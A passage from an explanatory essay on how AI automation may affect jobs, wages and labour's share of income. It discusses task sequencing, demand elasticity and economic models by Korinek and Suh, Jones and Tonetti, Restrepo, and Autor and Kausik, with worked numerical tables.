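Demirer and colleagues tested this with ratings of which tasks AI can do and Anthropic's data on which tasks people use AI for. They took the order of steps in business processes from a professional association's records. For a wider range of occupations, they had a language model put the tasks in order and checked its orderings against real records of work.

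AI-executed steps occurred in unbroken runs far more often than they would by chance. The link between neighbouring steps held up in a comparison of similar steps in different workflows. Among workflows with the same share of steps suited to AI, fewer of those steps were done with AI when they were scattered. The comparison of similar steps is the most persuasive test, because it partly answers the objection that neighbouring steps are often alike. It doesn't rule out that people in some lines of work are keener on AI and use it for everything. None of the tests measured pay or employment.

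If the mechanism is real, a human task is less likely to be automated when it is surrounded by other human work than when it falls between two automated steps. A worker could then lose a task despite doing it better than a machine. This is consistent with Kremer's account of what the task is worth while a person still does it.

### Demand

Amodei's version of the argument leaves out the role of demand, which Imas, one of the economists he credited, had already pointed out. In his newsletter aleximas, Imas and a co-author imagine a firm with ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each becomes able to make ten and customers buy no more calculators than before, the firm dismisses nine workers. If lower prices bring in enough new customers, it hires more. Imas, like Autor, puts the dividing line between cutting and adding jobs at a price elasticity of demand of one.

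The rule overstates how well workers do, because it holds only if labour is the firm's whole cost. The table shows how many workers the firm needs after the tenfold improvement. It assumes that the price falls in line with costs, that wages stay the same and that the AI is free. In the last column, materials make up half the original cost and don't get cheaper.

| Elasticity of demand | Labour is the whole cost | Labour is half the cost |
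|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 1.5 | 32 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 100 | 3.3 |

When materials are half the cost, the price falls by only 45%, and keeping all ten workers would take an elasticity of nearly 4. The optimistic case is therefore more plausible for legal advice, say, where most of the cost is people's time, than for manufactured goods, though clients would still have to buy ten times as much advice to keep all ten workers employed.

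Amodei appealed to the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Demand can grow that much, as it did for cloth, but for weavers the growth took most of a century. The speed of AI, which Amodei himself remarked on, is a reason to expect layoffs first, even in industries that eventually expand.

Demand limits the O-ring argument separately from skills, because a firm may need fewer people for the last human task even when better work on it adds more value to each calculator. The firm may keep everyone if workers use the freed time to make better calculators instead of more of them, but only if customers will pay for the improvement.

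### Jobs with few tasks

Imas and his co-author also argue that firms have the most reason to automate jobs with few tasks. Suppose automating one task costs $10 million. The firm can then do without the worker if that was the only task left in the job, but not if 19 others remain.

For a firm with 50 such workers on $80,000 a year, automating the only remaining task saves $4 million a year and pays for itself in two and a half years. If the task is one of 20 equal ones, the firm saves at most $200,000 a year, and only if it can use the spare time to cut staff, so recovering the cost would take at least 50 years.

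They therefore worry more about truck drivers than about management consultants, although consultants score higher on exposure. About 3 million Americans drive trucks. On long routes the job is mostly driving, since other people handle the logistics and loading. Companies such as Aurora Innovation already run autonomous trucks commercially on some routes. A consultant does at least seven or eight different tasks, from analyzing data to winning over a client's staff.

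The number of tasks in a job depends on how they are defined, since driving could be one task or dozens. The firm's decision depends on whether one investment removes the need for a person. The argument is sound on that reading, but a wide variety of tasks then protects a job less than it first seems, because a general-purpose model may do a consultant's analysis, slides and research for the price of one system.

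The firm's incentives also work most directly against the O-ring argument here. Once machines do 19 of a job's 20 tasks well, good work on the last task is worth more than ever, but so is a machine that can do it, because it would save the firm the entire salary. If the worker's pay has risen in the meantime, the firm would save even more. One reader of the newsletter concluded that people in such jobs would become more and more valuable and then suddenly stop being valuable.

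## Wages and labour's share as machines take over most or all tasks

If machines can eventually do the last human task in one job, they may be able to do the last human task in most jobs. The effect on workers can then be measured by the wage, which is what a worker earns, and by labour's share, which is the fraction of the economy's total income that goes to workers. Wages can rise while labour's share falls if total income grows fast enough.

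### A worked example

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, treat the whole economy as one large set of complementary tasks. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can perform every task people can.) Their results depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Kremer's multiplication amounts to an elasticity of one. Korinek and Suh assume a lower value, so even unlimited work on some tasks cannot make up for a shortage of work on the others. At 0.5, their formula for total output Y becomes

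1/Y = b²/K + (1−b)²/L

Here b is the fraction of tasks that machines can do, L is the amount of labour and K the amount of machine capacity. One unit of K does as much work as one unit of L on any task that machines can do.

Suppose an economy has one worker and machines with the capacity of 1,000 workers, and the machines can do 90% of the tasks. If their capacity is spread evenly, each of those tasks gets 1,111 units of work, while each of the remaining tasks gets only 10 from the worker. Output is 93 because the shortage of human work limits it. The wage, which is the extra output per unit from a small increase in labour, is 86.

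| Fraction of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 93 | 86 | 93% |
| 0.97 | 543 | 266 | 49% |
| 0.99 | 926 | 86 | 9% |
| 1 | 1,001 | 1 | 0.1% |

These numbers are only illustrative. As machines go from doing 90% of tasks to 99%, output rises tenfold and labour's share falls from 93% to 9%. The wage rises to a peak of about 266, then falls back to where it started. After the peak, the worker has so few tasks left that human work stops being scarce. At about 99.9%, human tasks get as much work as machine tasks do, and the wage is back to what it was without machines, although the economy is a thousand times richer. From then on, an extra worker is worth no more than an extra unit of machine capacity.

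The table holds machine capacity fixed. If capacity instead grows tenfold while machines can do 99% of tasks, the wage rises from 86 to about 2,550 and labour's share recovers to 51%. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* describes a race in which automating more tasks eventually lowers wages, while accumulating more machines raises them. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarizes the model, adds that wages may fall even if full automation never happens.

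### The case that bottlenecks keep pay high

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern's Kellogg School of Management, thinks workers will do well if machines become extremely good at most tasks but not all of them. In his 2026 AI Frontiers article, *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, he starts with farming, which employed 80% to 90% of American workers in the eighteenth century and employs less than 2% today. Real income per worker is now about 25 times higher, and by his figure labour still receives about two-thirds of national income.

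His explanation is that machines make their own output cheap, so people spend most of their money on what machines do badly. Corn costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm gate, but a pound of corn chips costs about $4. Most of the difference pays for processing, transport, packaging and retail, where people still do much of the work by hand. Computers have spread almost everywhere, yet American businesses' spending on computer equipment and software peaks at around 4% of gross domestic product (GDP).

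Jones therefore worries about AI that is only slightly better than people. Such AI takes over work without lowering prices much. In the worked example, when machines can do 90% of tasks, reducing their capacity from that of 1,000 workers to that of 10 lowers the wage from 86 to 1.2 and labour's share from 93% to 11%.

In the KQED interview *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks (with Ben Jones)*, Jones advised people to look for bottleneck tasks that computers can't yet do well, because those tasks bring income and lasting jobs. This advice is sounder for workers as a whole than for any one worker. If a bottleneck task is easy to learn, newcomers will push its pay down. But their departure makes labour scarcer in the jobs they leave, so easy entry can spread the gain across the workforce instead of destroying it.

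Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) use the same idea to predict growth in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They call the tasks weak links and set the elasticity of substitution between them at 0.3. If AI became infinitely productive at cognitive work that accounts for a third of GDP, total output would rise by less than a fifth, because the other two-thirds would limit it. However, the result is very sensitive to the elasticity. At 0.5 output would rise by half, and at 0.75 it would more than triple.

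Jones and Tonetti also simulate three long-run futures. If 3% of tasks can never be automated, labour's share eventually rises to 100%, and growth slows to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. If machines can eventually do every task, labour's share falls to zero and growth explodes. In an intermediate case, the fraction of tasks done by humans keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and labour's share stays a little over 60%. Labour's share is highest in the future with the slowest growth, so it is not enough on its own to judge workers' prospects.

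When Jones and Tonetti assume that AI continues past trends in American business, output follows almost the same path in all three futures for the next 75 years. On those assumptions, decades of growth figures could not reveal which future lay ahead. If machines throughout the economy improved as fast as they have in the computer industry, the full-automation path would instead reach infinite income before 2060. (No real economy can do that; it means growth has outrun the model.)

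Their estimates of past automation are less reliable than their theory. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over in each decade since 1950. They find that machines in American business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did, but that minimum drops to 0.1 points if the true pace of automation was half the tool's estimate. They label the numbers preliminary.

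In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) uses research to illustrate weak links. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. This weak link may be temporary, since choosing hypotheses is cognitive work that AI might also take over.

Gans and Goldfarb's O-ring paper shows that labour income can rise when machines take over part of a job, but labour's share of income can fall at the same time. In the worked example, moving from 90% to 97% automation triples the wage and nearly halves labour's share. After quoting the paper's abstract on his blog, Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that "the share of labor is unlikely to collapse". He may still be right, but that conclusion does not follow from the paper's result without the further premise that some essential tasks stay with people.

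### If machines can do every task

The economist Pascual Restrepo rejects that premise in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that AI will eventually be able to do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He uses "bottleneck" for work the economy needs more of in order to keep growing, such as producing energy or advancing science. He calls all other work "supplementary", including hospitality, the arts and customer support.

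He argues that machines will end up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did one kind, it would become ever scarcer relative to the rest, because the number of people is roughly fixed while computing power grows. At some point, it would become worthwhile to use computing power for that work too. Supplementary work may be left to people, because the economy can grow without more of it.

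After that, people are useful for the computing power they save. If replacing an accountant would take $20 of computing an hour, the accountant can earn at most $20 an hour. Wages stay above zero because computing always has some other use, but labour's share tends to zero as computing power grows without limit. In a second version of the model, AI also speeds up science. Restrepo's formula then implies that wages rise as technology improves, but more slowly than output, so labour's share still goes to zero.

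His own figures suggest that the limit is far off. He cites estimates that a human brain performs at least 10^16 operations a second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10^21. That equals about 100,000 brains, in a world of some eight billion people. Total computing power has surely grown since that 2023 estimate, but it would have needed to grow roughly 80,000-fold to match all human brains.

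Restrepo also argues that total wages cannot fall below their level before AGI, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. But he starts from an economy with no computing power. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, object that today's economy is already partly automated, and that moving from there to full automation might leave workers worse off. In the worked example, the wage under full automation is no lower than it was without machines but far below its peak under partial automation, which supports their objection.

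Thompson and his co-authors also point out that production needs inputs such as rare earth minerals, which neither people nor computers can readily make. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails in that case, because the zone without AI would have to compete for those inputs, but he expects AI to help expand the supply.

Luis Garicano, who helped develop the theory of strong and weak bundles, questions whether computing will stay scarce. In *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano 2025), income goes to whatever is scarce. If there is more computing power than there are problems ready for AI to work on, computing is free and there is no value in saving it. If AI can then work without a person, people who know less than it does lose their jobs, and most of the income goes to whoever owns the problems. If AI still needs a person for every problem, all the income goes to labour, but experts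 lose much of their advantage over other workers. Garicano thinks firms can avoid the bad outcome by finding new problems for AI, as long as turning a messy need into a clear, checkable task costs less than the solution is worth.

Korinek and Suh do not commit to either side on whether machines will be able to do everything. They rank tasks by the computation a machine would need and simulate four futures:

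- If there are always harder tasks left and machines take over a steady fraction of them, wages rise forever, at about the pace of the past century.
- If machines can do everything within 20 years, output grows far faster but wages collapse as full automation approaches.
- If that takes only five years, the same thing happens sooner.
- If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of harder tasks, wages collapse and later recover, once there are enough machines for human work to be scarce again.

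Korinek and Suh took the figures of five and 20 years from a range Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023, so these are scenarios, not predictions. They also find that wages could keep growing if society reserved enough jobs for people, such as priest and judge, even when machines could do them. Slowing automation could also help workers, but the economy would lose a growing amount of output.

The two camps therefore disagree mainly about which tasks will remain. Restrepo thinks enough computing power can make up for a missing human touch, and asks whether parents would refuse a sick child better care because a machine provided it. Thompson and his co-authors reply that no amount of computing could replace athletes, because spectators value human struggle. Benjamin Jones doubts that people will want robots to serve them in nearly everything. Even if Restrepo's critics are right about athletes, an economy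 can grow without more live sport. Wages can keep up with output only if some of the tasks that stay human are also essential to growth, and the work of priests and athletes is not a convincing example.

### When a falling share raises wages

Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that a falling labour share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them. They start from the identity that the hourly wage equals output per hour times labour's share. If automation cuts the share by 5% but raises output per hour by 10%, the wage rises by about 4.5%. They prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per hour worked. In their worked example, this share is about 52%. Automation raises the wage as it lowers labour's share towards that level, but lowers the wage if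 the share falls further.

Using data from the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom and nine other European countries, they then estimate that labour's share is above the wage-maximizing level in all twelve. In the United States, a 1% fall in the share (from 60% to 59.4%, say) would raise wages by about 2.4% with capital per hour unchanged. The American share fell by about 0.1% a year between 1954 and 2019, which would have added roughly 0.24% a year to wages, or about 16% of wage growth over the period. In the other countries the share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, and Autor and Kausik estimate that this reduced wage growth by about 6%.

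The theorem is sound, but the estimates are much weaker because they depend on the assumption that technology or investment caused the changes in labour's share. If firms gained market power instead, both labour's share and wages would fall, as Autor and Kausik acknowledge.

The predicted effect on wages also depends on the units used to measure capital. Their formula contains the logarithm of capital per hour worked, which they measure in dollars for the United States. Their American estimate implies a typical value of about $180, whose logarithm is about 5. In thousands of dollars, the logarithm would be about −2, and the predicted rise in wages could become a fall even though the economy was the same. The worked example avoids this problem by counting machines in units of the labour they replace, but dollars of capital have no natural scale. The finding that all twelve countries are on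 the favourable side therefore deserves little weight until someone shows that it holds in other units.

### How suddenly pay could fall

The reader of aleximas who predicted a sudden end to O-ring jobs expected a firm to wait while other companies developed tools for 19 of a job's 20 tasks, then automate the last one itself. The job would disappear almost overnight. Where tasks are separable, firms would automate gradually and workers would see it coming.

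Korinek and Suh give an example with a similarly steep fall in wages. With an elasticity of 0.2 and ten times as much machine capacity as labour, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and from about 83% onward they fall by roughly 85%. The fall is relative to the share of tasks automated, not to time, so it would be sudden only if the last tasks were automated quickly.

In Restrepo's model, whether wages drop suddenly depends on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, firms automate a worker's last task only once the wage has risen to the cost of the computing needed to do it, so there is no sudden drop. If the limit is know-how, computing may already cost less than the wage when someone works out how to automate the task, and the wage then falls at once to that cost. A sudden drop is therefore more plausible for work that AI will do cheaply from the moment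 it becomes capable of it. Even then, firms need time to adopt the technology. Mobile banking eliminated many bank teller jobs, but the 39% decline took 15 years.

Gans explains that pay is hard to predict at this stage because the worker's contribution may be worth more than ever, but the firm also has a better alternative if the worker asks for a raise. Pay could therefore stall before a machine takes over the last task.

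Workers as a group could lose out even if those still employed were highly paid. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, model jobs that survive as long as at least one core task needs a person. Near full automation, total labour income can shrink because fewer of these jobs remain, while average income in them holds steady or rises. Accounting clerks went through a mild version of this between 1980 and 2018.

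### AI and the decline in America's labour share

Labour's share was falling in the United States long before generative AI. Autor and Kausik cite Bureau of Labor Statistics figures of 67.8% in 1987 and 58.4% in 2019. Besides technology, they list globalization, changes in market structure, weaker unions and demographic change among the leading explanations. A further fall would therefore not by itself show that AI was the cause.

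Productivity figures would help only a little in explaining a fall in labour's share. If machines were taking over many tasks and doing them far better than people, output per hour should be growing unusually fast. A falling share with ordinary productivity growth could mean that AI is replacing workers without producing much more, which is what Benjamin Jones fears from mediocre machines. It could equally mean that companies are keeping more of their income as profit for reasons unrelated to AI. To separate these explanations, economists would need to know whether labour's share is falling fastest in the firms and industries that use AI most, which national totals don't show.
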